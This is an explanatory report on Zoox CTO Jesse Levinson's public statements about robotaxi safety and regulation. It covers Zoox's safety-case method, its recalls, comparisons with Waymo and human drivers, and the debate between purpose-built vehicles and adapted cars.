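# Jesse Levinson's public statements on autonomous vehicle safety and regulation

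## Jesse Levinson, Zoox and the record of his statements

Jesse Levinson is the co-founder and chief technology officer of Zoox, a company in Foster City, California, that builds and runs driverless taxis. Amazon has owned Zoox since 2020. The vehicles have no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat, and passengers in Las Vegas have paid to ride in them since August 2026. In talks and interviews since 2017, Levinson has discussed how safe a driverless vehicle must be before release, whether to design it from scratch or adapt an ordinary car, and how federal rules written for human drivers should apply to it.

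Four terms come up often in that discussion. A robotaxi is a driverless vehicle in a company's fleet that passengers summon with an app. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving, with no human expected to take over. Driver assistance is software that steers and brakes while a person at the wheel watches the road and stays ready to take over. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which engineers designed a system to drive.

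An automated driving system (ADS) can still get remote help. *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a robotaxi that stopped in smoke at a fire scene and reversed out after a Zoox employee gave it remote guidance.

Levinson explained these distinctions to students in a talk with his co-founder, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Self-Driving Cars for Everyone* (2017). He used the levels of automation defined by SAE, an engineering standards body. Levels 1 and 2 cover cruise control and lane keeping, and he put Tesla's Autopilot of the time at Level 2. He said a Level 3 car does almost everything, but the person behind the wheel has to keep paying attention. (SAE's own definition is looser and lets the driver look away until the system signals for a takeover.) A Level 4 car needs no attention from anyone but works only in certain conditions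 or places, such as daytime or one part of a city. A Level 5 car can drive more or less anywhere a human can.

Levinson told the students that Zoox was trying to reach Level 5. Nine years later it operates at Level 4, and his description of the product had moved in that direction long before the public could ride in it. In a 2021 interview with GeekWire, a technology news site, he volunteered trips the first vehicle would not make, such as the Bay Area to Lake Tahoe with all of one's luggage. In Forbes' *Part 3 In A Conversation With Zoox's Jesse Levinson*, apparently from 2022, he said robotaxis might also avoid some badly designed intersections, and a fleet might sit out half a percent or 1% of the year because of extreme weather. He thought that was much better than waiting until the vehicles could handle everything. This argument for launching within an ODD depends on the company owning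 the fleet, since a company can keep its own vehicles off a road in a way that it cannot with cars it has sold.

### Stanford and the Urban Challenge

Levinson studied at Princeton, then chose Stanford largely because researchers there had begun working on self-driving cars. He completed a doctorate and postdoctoral research in computer science under Sebastian Thrun, the roboticist who led Stanford's racing team. Levinson joined the team in time for the Urban Challenge of November 2007, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held on a former air base in Victorville, California.

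DARPA's earlier races sent robot vehicles across open desert. The Urban Challenge put them in a mock town, with nobody aboard, and gave them six hours to cover about 60 miles while obeying California traffic law. They had to merge, pass, park and take turns at intersections among other robot vehicles and human-driven cars. Levinson remembers it as the first time autonomous vehicles had dealt in any real way with other moving objects.

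Carnegie Mellon University's team took first place and $2 million, and Stanford's car, Junior, came second and took $1 million. The confusion in Levinson's biographies seems to come from a shortened phrase. The Computer History Museum's *Jesse Levinson* and the World Economic Forum's *Jesse Levinson*, both short profiles, credit him with algorithms for the "$1M-winning entry", which is accurate but slightly misleading. STVP's *Jesse Levinson*, a profile from Stanford's entrepreneurship program, omits the sum and calls it the "winning entry", which is wrong. Stanford had won the previous race, in the desert in 2005, which may have contributed to the error.

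When asked at Stanford for a defining moment, Levinson described the night before the race. He recalled that only four people had written the car's code and that they had frozen it several days earlier. DARPA had planned to hand over the digital map file on the morning of the race but released it the evening before to spare the teams surprises. In every earlier file, a straight road had one waypoint at each end. The new file had one every meter, roughly 20 times as many as the team expected. It was about 11 p.m., and the software was too slow to load the file.

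The team spent three hours that evening arguing over how to read the file and search the road network. Thrun sided with Levinson, who coded his version. By Levinson's account, the car drove for six hours the next day without a serious mistake, and he concluded that self-driving cars were possible and would eventually arrive. A less optimistic reading is that the fault lay in an assumption that every previous file had satisfied, so more practice on those files would not have exposed it.

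### The founding of Zoox

After the race Levinson stayed at Stanford and led its self-driving car team for five years, according to the World Economic Forum's profile. Friends had gone to Google, and he admired the work there, but he told the Stanford audience that Google didn't seem to know what the product would be. He doubted that the car companies saw the future at all. He had no answer either, so he kept doing research.

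Levinson founded Zoox in July 2014 with Tim Kentley-Klay, an Australian who ran animation studios in Melbourne and had no engineering training. Kentley-Klay wanted to build a new vehicle and a new business around it. Levinson first thought the plan was "probably nuts," but he changed his mind after they talked for an hour.

Zoox's business idea has stayed the same since. Levinson told GeekWire that private cars sit unused 96% of the time, and that ride-hailing means paying a chauffeur for every trip, which few people can afford to do all the time. A shared fleet of driverless electric vehicles would spread the cost of each vehicle over many riders, so Zoox sells rides and keeps the vehicles. The founders also decided early that they needed a vehicle designed from the start to have no human driver.

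### Promised dates and actual dates

At the 2017 talk, one of the founders said Zoox was on a five-year development program that had started in 2015 and had to finish in 2020 with a service ready to scale in cities. The transcript rarely labels its speakers, but this one spoke of "Jesse and I", so it was almost certainly Kentley-Klay. When the interviewer asked Levinson whether robots would really pick people up wherever they wanted, he replied, "That's the idea," but did not repeat the year. Zoox then had about 240 employees and was testing adapted Toyota Highlanders in Menlo Park.

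Kentley-Klay left in 2018, and Aicha Evans, an Intel executive, became chief executive early the next year. Amazon agreed in June 2020 to buy Zoox for about $1.2 billion, and Zoox first showed its vehicle to the public that December. A few months later, Levinson told GeekWire that the company was putting on the finishing touches before the vehicle went onto public roads. Zoox opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas on September 10, 2025, nearly five years after first showing the vehicle, and began taking riders from a waiting list in San Francisco that November.

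Levinson made the next forecast himself, and it was more guarded. In December 2025, he told the Fortune Brainstorm AI conference that Zoox would offer paid rides in Las Vegas in early 2026 and in the San Francisco Bay Area later that year, if federal and state regulators approved (Gerut, 2025, *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026*). The federal approval came at the end of July. *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026) describes it as the first US exemption of its kind. Zoox started charging in Las Vegas on August 10.

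The 2020 date was a judgment about engineering, and it was off by years. The early 2026 date for Las Vegas slipped by a few months, and Zoox seems to have been waiting mainly for permission, since it was collecting fares within two weeks of the exemption. The San Francisco timeline is harder to explain by a wait for permission. A Chinese-language news item, CFi.CN's *Zoox创始人：Robotaxi竞赛后发优势更显著* (2026), reports that Zoox now expects to charge there only in early to mid-2027, and that it intends to meet its own standards for safety, reliability and customer experience before expanding paid service.

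In the same item, Levinson argues that going first in robotaxis is not necessarily an advantage. Profit requires thousands of vehicles, but more miles bring more crashes, and a crash can damage public trust in a company or bring tighter regulation. A latecomer can learn from the leader's trouble. This view is convenient for a latecomer like Zoox, but it has some support. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the US market, recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in 2026 after more than a dozen incidents involving freeway construction zones or ramp closures. Zoox also had a recall that summer, despite its small fleet. Popa (2026), in *Zoox published its safety maths weeks after a fleet recall*, puts the number of vehicles recalled at 105, which was every robotaxi Zoox had.

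It is too early to judge his longest-range forecast. In the Forbes interview, he said he hoped most of the world's major urban areas would have adopted robotaxis by 2032, whether from Zoox or someone else.

### Zoox at the end of 2026

The company remains small. Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas*, based partly on a ride with Levinson in August 2026, reports that Zoox has built a little more than 100 robotaxis. CFi.CN reports that fewer than 100 were deployed in December, across six markets. By August, Zoox's robotaxis had carried nearly 1 million riders and covered more than 3 million miles on public roads, up from 1 million miles the previous December. Waymo's had covered more than 220 million miles, over 70 times as many, and were making about 500,000 trips a week in 11 cities.

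Service differs a good deal from city to city:

| City | Who could ride in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Las Vegas | The general public, for a fare |
| San Francisco | Members of an early-rider program with a waiting list, free of charge |
| Austin and Miami | Riders carried since earlier in 2026, with no paid service yet |
| Atlanta | No public rides yet |
| Los Angeles (Santa Monica) | Employees, their families and friends |

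Zoox's service is furthest along in Las Vegas, where rides to and from the airport began in September (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*). Since November, customers there have also been able to book a Zoox through the Uber app. In San Francisco, Maxwell reports, Zoox has added eight neighborhoods and now runs from 7 a.m. to 2 a.m., but it has given no date for opening the service to everyone. CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come* (2026) reports that the first vehicles were driving in a few northwestern districts of the city in November. Zoox started in Los Angeles the same month, with a public waiting list to follow in 2027 (Hall, 2026, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*).

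Zoox hopes to build 10,000 robotaxis a year someday. Levinson told Axios that reaching scale would cost "double-digit billions" of dollars. He had already warned the Fortune audience that Zoox would not bring in significant revenue for Amazon for at least several more years.

That spending is also the clearest measure of Levinson's commercial interest. He co-founded Zoox and runs its technology, and the investment pays off only if the public accepts that the vehicles are safe, building them from scratch proves better than adapting existing cars, and federal rules allow them.

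### Where he has spoken

The record of Levinson's views consists mostly of interviews and talks. The 2017 Stanford talk and the 2021 GeekWire interview are the most useful early sources because he explains his reasoning at length in both, though GeekWire edited its transcript and the Stanford transcript doesn't always make clear which founder is speaking. He also answered questions about competition and public trust in a September 2021 podcast, Audioboom's *The Road Ahead for Self-Driving Taxis*. He appeared on the Robot Brains podcast in 2023 and at TechCrunch Disrupt in 2024.

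The later sources are more numerous but more often secondhand. In June 2025 Levinson spoke with Maya Ajmera, who heads Society for Science, the organization behind the student science fair where he had won an award in 2000. *Society alum revving towards future autonomous vehicles* (Vargas) is the organization's own friendly account of that event. Two Fortune articles cover his Brainstorm AI talk of December 2025. Gerut's article deals mainly with launch dates and money, while *Amazon's ride-hailing exec wants to 'move people around' in robotaxis* (Rogelberg, 2025) leads with Levinson's pitch that the vehicle is more sociable than its rivals. The Axios interview of August 2026, published when Zoox was about to charge its first fares, quotes him only briefly. No signed op-ed by Levinson or testimony by him to a legislature has been found.

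Other people also speak for Zoox, sometimes on subjects where a statement from Levinson, its chief technology officer, would be most useful. In August 2026 the company published its safety case, the structured argument for why its robotaxi is safe enough to deploy. Qi Hommes, the vice president in charge of system design and mission assurance, explained it in Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Her words, like Zoox's filings with regulators, are evidence of the company's position, which Levinson may well share, but they are not his own statements.

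## How much safer than a human driver a robotaxi must be

Levinson judges robotaxis against human drivers, and the standard he describes has become stricter. In 2017 he mainly forecast how many crashes the technology would prevent. By 2021 he was setting a condition for release, and by 2025 he was talking about how hard it had been to prove that Zoox met it.

A student at Stanford asked Levinson how a robot without emotions would avoid accidents. According to Stanford eCorner's transcript, he answered that human error causes 96% of accidents, which he called good news for autonomous technology. He said a self-driving vehicle has sensors facing every direction, reacts faster than a person and never texts or drinks. He thought such vehicles could remove "probably around 95% of accidents" just by being attentive and "not doing stupid things." Removing the last 5% would take AI that understood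 people's gestures and emotions, but he expected at least a tenfold improvement before then. Stanford eCorner's *Safety and Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a short clip of the answer, identifies him as the speaker.

Four years later he told GeekWire that a company must be able to show its vehicle is "unambiguously and quantifiably significantly safer than humans" before releasing it. He considered it inappropriate to run some experiments, decide that the result "seems pretty good" and see what happens on the road.

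Levinson's 2025 remarks come from a Society for Science event on June 25, which the organization recorded and posted on YouTube. *Jesse Levinson on autonomous vehicle safety*, a page on CEOInterviews, a site that collects executives' quotations, reports that he called the safety case the biggest technical challenge and described it as "a set of quantitative arguments" that the vehicle will drive more safely than a human in the same environment. In another excerpt on the site, he asks for "superhuman safety," and the site's profile of him gives Zoox's internal standard as "many, many times better than humans" at avoiding collisions. Vargas's account for the host doesn't include these lines, but reports that he emphasized quantifying safety to build public trust.

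These phrases set different standards. A vehicle that crashes 1% less often than people do is safer than a human, but it is not many times better.

Some advocates argue that if robotaxis already crash less than people do, rules that hold them back are effectively killing people. Zipper (2026) describes and rejects this argument in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, acknowledged the tension between speed and caution on the Masters of Scale podcast *AI & the future of safety*, saying she constantly asks herself, "Are we going as fast as we can, but as slow as necessary?" With a fleet of about 100 vehicles, caution does little direct harm because it affects so few trips. A wide safety margin also protects the public if the company has overestimated how safe its vehicles are.

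Even a strict per-mile safety standard doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that deaths per person matter more than deaths per mile, because pleasant robotaxis may lead people to travel more. If driving became 20% safer per mile and people drove 30% more, deaths would rise by 4%.

### The human-error figures

Levinson's 96% is close to a figure used across the industry. Waymo (2017) wrote in an early safety report that 94% of US crashes involve human error. That figure comes from a survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety. NHTSA's investigators recorded a "critical reason" for each crash, usually the last failure in the chain of events, and assigned it to a driver about 94% of the time. NHTSA cautioned that the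 critical reason was not the same as the cause. If a driver braked too late at a badly designed junction, the crash could count toward the 94% even though a better junction might have prevented it.

In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, used the same survey to estimate that self-driving cars would avoid about a third of the crashes if their only advantages were perceiving more than people do and never becoming drunk or drowsy. Many of the other crashes involved choices, such as driving too fast for the conditions, or wrong guesses about what someone else would do. A computer avoids those only if its designers make it drive cautiously and predict well. Levinson's "not doing stupid things" includes that work too, but he made it sound much easier than it is.

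Human error can still contribute to a crash when a computer is driving the robotaxi. In April 2025, an e-bike rider in San Francisco veered into the path of a Zoox vehicle against a red crosswalk signal. The vehicle braked hard, but contact was "unavoidable," according to the crash report Zoox filed with California DMV (2025). In Phoenix in November 2026, a speeding car struck a Waymo stopped at an intersection and pushed it into a second Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. The crash injured three people, one of them critically, as Wong (2026) reported in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*. At the Stanford talk, Levinson's co-founder joked that Zoox would need to ban all other cars from America, because the problem was "people hitting us."

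Computers also make new errors. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's center for transportation technology, told Zipper that about 95% of the accidents and disengagements of autonomous vehicles happen in situations that are routine for a human. Subtracting human error from today's crashes therefore overstates how many crashes autonomous vehicles would prevent.

### What Waymo's record shows

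Waymo has driven far enough to test the forecast. In September 2026, it published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. (The 220 million that Axios gave in August was evidently an older count.) Compared with benchmark crash rates for human drivers on comparable roads, Waymo's vehicles were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. They were in 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. Waymo counted crashes regardless of fault.

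An 82% reduction is about a fivefold improvement, less than the tenfold improvement Levinson predicted. The improvement for serious injuries is twentyfold, well above his prediction. Both reductions are also much larger than the insurance institute's one third, which suggests that Waymo's software avoids many bad decisions as well as lapses of attention.

Critics question the comparison. Liu told Zipper in January 2026 that Waymo controls which information it shares, and that its cars had driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Koopman noted that about half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passengers, so fewer people are aboard to be hurt. The lack of passengers can't explain the results for pedestrians and cyclists, though.

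Waymo's record is good evidence that an automated driving system can be much safer than human drivers in American cities. It is much weaker evidence about Zoox, which has different software, a different vehicle and its own remote staff. Joseph Young, a spokesperson for the insurance institute, told Zipper there wasn't enough data on Zoox to draw any conclusion. Two companies' safety records have already differed widely in San Francisco, where Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, also tested robotaxis. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi there dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path.

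### How Zoox's safety case works

Zoox based its argument for releasing its robotaxi mostly on calculation. The vehicle has no controls for a human test driver, so the company needed an analytical approach "rather than just driving a lot of miles," Zoox's Qi Hommes told Axios. Zoox explained how the calculation works in an August 2026 article about its framework.

The result is an estimate of the average number of miles the fleet would drive between collisions, between injuries and between deaths. Zoox calls it the CIF metric, for collision, injury and fatality. It counts even minor injuries and covers everyone in a collision, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

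To set a target, Zoox starts with federal data on crashes and miles driven. It separates human crash rates by road speed, then weights them by the mix of roads its robotaxis will encounter. As a made-up example, suppose people have 5 collisions per million miles on slow streets and 2.5 on faster roads. If a robotaxi drives 60% of its miles on slow streets and 40% on faster roads, the human benchmark is 3 + 1 = 4 collisions per million miles. A national average could be much too high or too low for that mix of roads.

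The estimate for the driving software comes largely from simulation. One set of programs searches for the conditions most likely to cause a simulated collision, then tries variations on them. This finds weaknesses but exaggerates how often they matter, so Zoox weights the results by how often its fleet meets each situation on real roads. If a situation came up once every 100,000 miles and the simulated robotaxi crashed in one of every 1,000 variations, that situation would add one collision per 100 million miles to the estimate. Zoox also replays recorded drives through the newest software and stages some difficult scenes on closed courses.

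Zoox then adds the risk from the vehicle itself, such as a failed sensor or computer, and from operations, such as mistakes by remote staff or failures of their tools. In the invented example, suppose the company's target is half the human rate, or 2 collisions per million miles. Software with a rate of 1.9 would meet the target by itself, but another 0.1 from the vehicle and 0.1 from operations bring the total to 2.1, which is too high. The total can therefore exceed the target even when each part looks acceptable.

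The total has to meet the target before Zoox puts any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or procedures on public roads, a requirement Zoox calls safety clearance. Before Zoox clears new software for driverless use, the software also has to drive adapted test cars while people monitor it. Very rare emergencies barely affect an average, so Zoox tests the robotaxi in a separate set of simulated emergencies, where it has to do at least as well as a competent human.

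Zoox's method is detailed, but the company has published neither the target nor the fleet's current result. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) notes that the company "never defines how much safer counts as significant." Levinson said in 2021 that the safety advantage had to be quantifiable, and Zoox may well have quantified it without publishing the figure.

### What 3 million miles can prove

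Hommes told Axios that 3 million miles of real driving had given Zoox "quite a high confidence in our analytical prediction." Those miles justify more confidence about some kinds of events than others.

Death rates are the hardest to test because deaths are so rare. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death, according to Zipper. At that rate, we would expect about 0.04 deaths in 3 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 96% chance of driving that far without a death. Even a fleet ten times as deadly would have a 69% chance, so 3 million miles without a death is almost no evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers.

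A record without deaths is useful evidence only if the fleet has driven far enough that one no safer than human drivers would probably have had a death. If deaths happen at random at a steady rate, the chance of none is e^(−n), where n is the number expected. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3. At one death per 80 million miles, a fleet would therefore have to drive 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as the average driver. (At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is 250 million.) A single death raises the requirement to about 380 million miles, and showing that the fleet is twice as safe takes 480 million miles without a death. Zoox drove about 2 million miles between December 2025 and August 2026. At that pace, it would need roughly 80 years to reach 240 million.

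Waymo hasn't settled the question either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles gave Waymo a higher death rate than the average driver's, though Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either crash. But average drivers would have had about 1.6 deaths over that distance, so two deaths could come from a fleet that is safer or less safe than they are. The comparison is also unfair to Waymo because the national rate divides deaths by the miles of every vehicle on the road, while Raifman's calculation counts any fatal crash involving a Waymo car entirely against Waymo. Waymo's director of safety research agreed that the company hadn't driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and Koopman thinks that will take around 2 billion miles.

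Injuries are far more common, so the same test needs far fewer miles. Waymo's analysis estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 270 million miles, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 1,030 crashes for human drivers, or 3.8 per million miles, which is about 11 in 3 million miles. If Zoox's robotaxis had been in five or fewer over that distance, they would have beaten the human benchmark with 95% confidence. To show that their rate was less than half the human rate, they could have been in one at most. The exact numbers would change with Zoox's mix of roads, and Waymo's analysis doesn't cover Las Vegas, but 3 million miles is enough for a meaningful test. Minor collisions are even more frequent, so a test based on them would need fewer miles still.

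So Hommes's confidence is reasonable for collisions and perhaps for injuries. For deaths, Zoox has to rely on its model.

### Zoox's crashes and recalls

NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026, according to The Next Web. Dividing that number by the robotaxis' mileage would be a mistake, because Zoox also reports crashes of its adapted test cars. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces one such report, in which a Toyota Highlander stopped abruptly after a left turn in San Francisco and the car behind hit it.

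The recalls are more informative. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report the defect to NHTSA and fix it. Each Zoox recall has meant a software update. The Next Web counted the July 2026 recall as the fourth in about 13 months, but NHTSA's files contain five in 16 months.

| Recall | Vehicles | Software fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 258 | Braked unnecessarily hard | Motorcycles hit two test cars from behind in April 2024 |
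| Early May 2025 | 270 | Above 40 mph, wrongly predicted that a car edging out of a driveway would keep going | An empty robotaxi and a car collided in Las Vegas; no injuries |
| Late May 2025 | 270 | Could lose track of a person lying beside a stopped vehicle | An e-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi and fell; the robotaxi began to move but didn't touch the rider |
| December 2025 | 332 | Crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections | 62 instances; no collisions |
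| July 2026 | 105 | Could fail to detect heavy smoke | An empty robotaxi drove into a fire scene; no injuries |

Zoox and its regulator disagreed about the risk behind the first recall. In a chronology that NHTSA published, Zoox says it told the agency that it saw no defect, because the situations were unlikely and the harm was low. Zoox then issued the recall "in light of NHTSA's position." NHTSA investigators determined that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and motorcyclists, and that three of the collisions caused injuries. The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) mentions only two incidents. Braking problems continued after the recall. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reported that hard braking had injured test drivers at both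 companies. The CIF metric counts harm to people in a collision, so it would seem to exclude injuries from braking alone.

Zoox responded quickly to the two crashes of spring 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the company paused all driverless driving after the Las Vegas collision, found the cause within three days and put new software through safety clearance within a week. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes another full pause, of almost two weeks, after the e-scooter collision.

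Zoox took much longer to fix the lane crossings. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) traces the problem to a wide right turn on August 26, 2025, two weeks before the company opened its service to the public. Updates in November and December each fixed some of the causes. The report mentions no pause in service in the meantime, although some of the robotaxis had stopped in front of an oncoming lane.

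The smoke recall shows another limit of the method. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that on June 20, 2026, the robotaxi drove into a fire scene that had no cones around it. Zoox found no similar events and updated the software on July 15. NHTSA's letter about the recall, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), named two dangers, a crash and getting in the way of first responders. Blocking a fire engine can lead to a death without any collision, so it wouldn't show up in the CIF metric. Zoox does track other measures, including near misses and traffic violations, but it hasn't published its targets for them.

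Faulty software also reached the road in every case, although the framework requires clearance before each release. A simulation can test only the situations that engineers thought to include or search programs generated. In 2017, Levinson's co-founder named "unknown unknowns" as the biggest risk. Waymo has a much longer record but the same problem, as its recall over freeway construction zones showed. A fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still make mistakes that hardly any human would make.

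### Independent proof

The main objection to Zoox's safety case is that the company chose the method, supplied the data, set the target and judged the result. Axios noted that a published framework is not independent certification. Liu told Zipper that he hadn't seen any "unbiased, transparent analysis" of autonomous vehicle safety from any developer. He wants the raw data and experiments that control for weather and road conditions. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, argues that safety claims are incomplete without details of the remote help that vehicles get from humans.

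Zoox's estimate includes errors by remote staff, which partly answers Cummings. More broadly, Zoox says that publishing its method lets regulators and the public examine it, and that the company keeps checking its predictions against real driving. No federal standard specifies how well an automated system must drive, so Zoox had no official test to pass. NHTSA will provide some outside supervision under the July 2026 exemption by issuing operating authorizations that it can expand as the technology develops.

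Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update, because different software drove the earlier miles. If he is right, Zoox can't treat its 3 million miles as the record of one system. The best argument for Zoox's calculation is that no company could drive hundreds of millions of miles before every release. Companies need some way to judge new software in advance, and a calculation like Zoox's is a sensible one.

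Outsiders can't check that calculation without data from Zoox. Waymo (2025) publishes its driverless miles in each location, a list of its crashes that researchers can match to federal reports, and its comparisons with human benchmarks. If Zoox published the same data, anyone could count the injury crashes in its 3 million miles and see whether there were more than five.

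## Purpose-built vehicles, adapted cars and driver assistance

Zoox relies so heavily on calculation because its robotaxi is a purpose-built vehicle, designed from the start to have no human driver. Waymo uses adapted cars, which are ordinary models fitted with sensors and computers to drive themselves. Levinson has argued since 2017 that a new vehicle is worth the extra trouble, partly because it can be safer.

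### Levinson's case for a new vehicle

Asked at Stanford how much of its technology Zoox had to build itself, Levinson cited the iPhone. According to Stanford eCorner's transcript, he said Apple had designed the phone's hardware and software together, rather than putting a new operating system on a Motorola Razr or a BlackBerry, or building a new phone to run Windows Mobile. He thought designing the two together mattered even more for autonomous vehicles. Zoox could decide where to put its sensors and how much computing power to install, but it would still buy ordinary parts, such as batteries and motors, from suppliers.

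The iPhone is evidence that joint design can make a product popular, but not that it can make one safe. Levinson argued more directly about safety in 2021, when he told GeekWire that a company building a safety-critical system needs to "own the entire stack" so that it can certify and validate the system. Suppose a supplier changes the software in a brake controller, and the brakes respond a tenth of a second later. At 40 mph, the vehicle travels another 6 feet before it starts to slow down. A company that designed the whole vehicle would know about the change and could repeat its tests. A company that buys its cars has to rely on the carmaker to tell it, although a good contract can require that.

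Levinson also said in 2017 that cars aren't necessarily designed to stay safe when several components fail, and that Zoox would build in some ability to keep working. The driver of an ordinary car can compensate when a part fails, for example by turning the wheel harder if the power steering stops working, but a robotaxi's passengers can't. EVMagz reports that the current robotaxi has two batteries and duplicate steering and braking systems. If a battery fails, the vehicle can still pull over, turn on its hazard lights and open its doors.

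The sensors follow the same principle. Each of the robotaxi's four top corners carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each corner covers 270 degrees, everything except the view across the vehicle's own roof. Because each corner misses a different quarter of the circle, three corners can detect any distant object that nothing blocks, and at least two still can if one corner fails.

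His last engineering argument was that cars aren't built for the wear of driving 100,000 miles a year for four years. Kentley-Klay, his co-founder, added that the vehicle would work 16 hours a day, which implies an average speed of about 17 mph. Kentley-Klay also made the harshest remarks about adapted cars that day. CEOInterviews' *Tim Kentley-Klay* (2017), a machine-made transcript with the speakers labeled, attributes to him the line dismissing those cars' sensors as "roof racks."

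Zoox hasn't yet shown that its vehicle can keep up that pace. Its fleet drove 2 million miles in the eight months to August 2026, while growing from about 50 robotaxis to about 100. That is between 30,000 and 60,000 miles a year for each vehicle.

Levinson told GeekWire that the new design would also make a better product and a better business, and he has emphasized those benefits in later talks. At the Fortune conference in 2025, he described face-to-face seating, active suspension and a climate zone for each passenger, as Gerut reported. The large battery saves money because it needs less charging, and Rogelberg reports that Levinson also called it a safety feature, since passengers are more likely to reach their destination if something breaks. When Zoox updated the vehicle in June 2026, most of the interior changes, such as thicker padding, were for comfort, according to The Next Web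 (2026). Comfort may win customers, but it doesn't prevent crashes, and it could lead to more of them if Koopman is right that pleasant robotaxis will make people travel more.

### The case for adapted cars

Waymo buys cars from Jaguar, Geely and Hyundai, which already know how to mass-produce them. Zoox has to get the vehicle, the factory and the driving software right at the same time, a risk that Axios pointed out.

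Waymo has far more driverless experience than Zoox. Its cars averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Zoox's robotaxis had driven fewer miles than that in total by early August. With a fleet of roughly 3,900, Waymo averages about 50,000 miles per car a year, so adapted cars are already used about as heavily as Zoox's vehicles.

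Adapted cars can also have many of the features Levinson wants. Waymo's 2017 safety report described backup steering, braking, power and computing in its adapted minivans. Waymo's Jaguars carry 29 cameras as well as lidar and radar, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's self-driving mode is 'a bit stressful' to use* (2024). A new vehicle still gives engineers more freedom to place the sensors well.

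An adapted car's other big advantage is that a person can drive it. Waymo drove millions of miles with people supervising, and could then use the same cars without them. At the HumanX conference in March 2025, Levinson recalled that "a lot of really good engineers" at Zoox wanted a steering wheel and pedals in the robotaxi until it rarely needed a human, which he called "a little bit of a comfort blanket" (PYMNTS, *Zoox CTO*).

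A human at the controls can prevent a crash while the company is still finding its mistakes, and each intervention points to something worth investigating. Levinson argues that temporary controls would have compromised the design. Zoox's vehicle drives equally well in both directions and its passengers face each other, so it has no natural place for a driver. Adding one would have meant testing a somewhat different vehicle from the one Zoox planned to release.

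### What Zoox learns from its test cars

Zoox tests new software in adapted cars with people at the controls before clearing it for driverless use. Fortune (2025) describes these cars as Toyota Highlander hybrids with radar, lidar and safety drivers. For its expansion to Austin and Miami, Zoox planned to map each city briefly and then send Highlanders into small areas near the business and entertainment districts, according to The Robot Report.

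Results from the Highlander tests should carry over best to the robotaxi when the vehicle itself doesn't matter much. If the software misclassifies a police officer's hand signal in a Highlander, it will probably do the same in a robotaxi. Zoox's recalls show that the two fleets share software. The December 2025 recall covered 332 vehicles when Zoox had about 50 robotaxis, so most of the vehicles with the faulty software must have been test cars.

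Other results will carry over less well because the robotaxi has four-wheel steering, a different shape and sensors in different places. Other drivers may also react differently to a vehicle with no obvious front. One of the 2025 recalls concerned a person lying beside a stopped robotaxi, and how well a vehicle can detect someone there depends partly on where its sensors are.

The safety driver also complicates the results, because when a person takes over, engineers have to simulate what the software would have done next. Zoox can simulate the robotaxi's own sensors and handling too. Outsiders would need a comparison of problems in the Highlanders with later problems in the robotaxis, but Zoox doesn't appear to have published one.

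### Does the vehicle's design prevent crashes?

No published evidence isolates the effect of a purpose-built design on crashes or injuries. Zoox says that designing the vehicle, software and fleet together lets it improve safety continuously. Vargas, in the account of Levinson's 2025 talk, also says the purpose-built approach makes the robotaxi safer, but neither Zoox nor Vargas gives a measurement.

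Comparing Zoox's crash rate with Waymo's wouldn't show whether purpose-built vehicles are safer than adapted cars, because the companies differ in many other ways. A good test would run the same software in both kinds of vehicle on the same roads. Zoox comes closest to being able to do this, but the safety drivers in its Highlanders prevent some of the crashes the test would need to count. Protection during a crash is easier to study, because engineers could crash both vehicles at the same speed and compare the forces on the dummies inside.

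Waymo's record shows that a large improvement over human drivers doesn't require a purpose-built vehicle. The serious crash rate of its adapted cars is already 95% below the human benchmark, so even a perfect vehicle could eliminate only the remaining 5%. A purpose-built design may still be safer, but its advantage over a good adapted car is probably much smaller than the advantage of either over a human driver.

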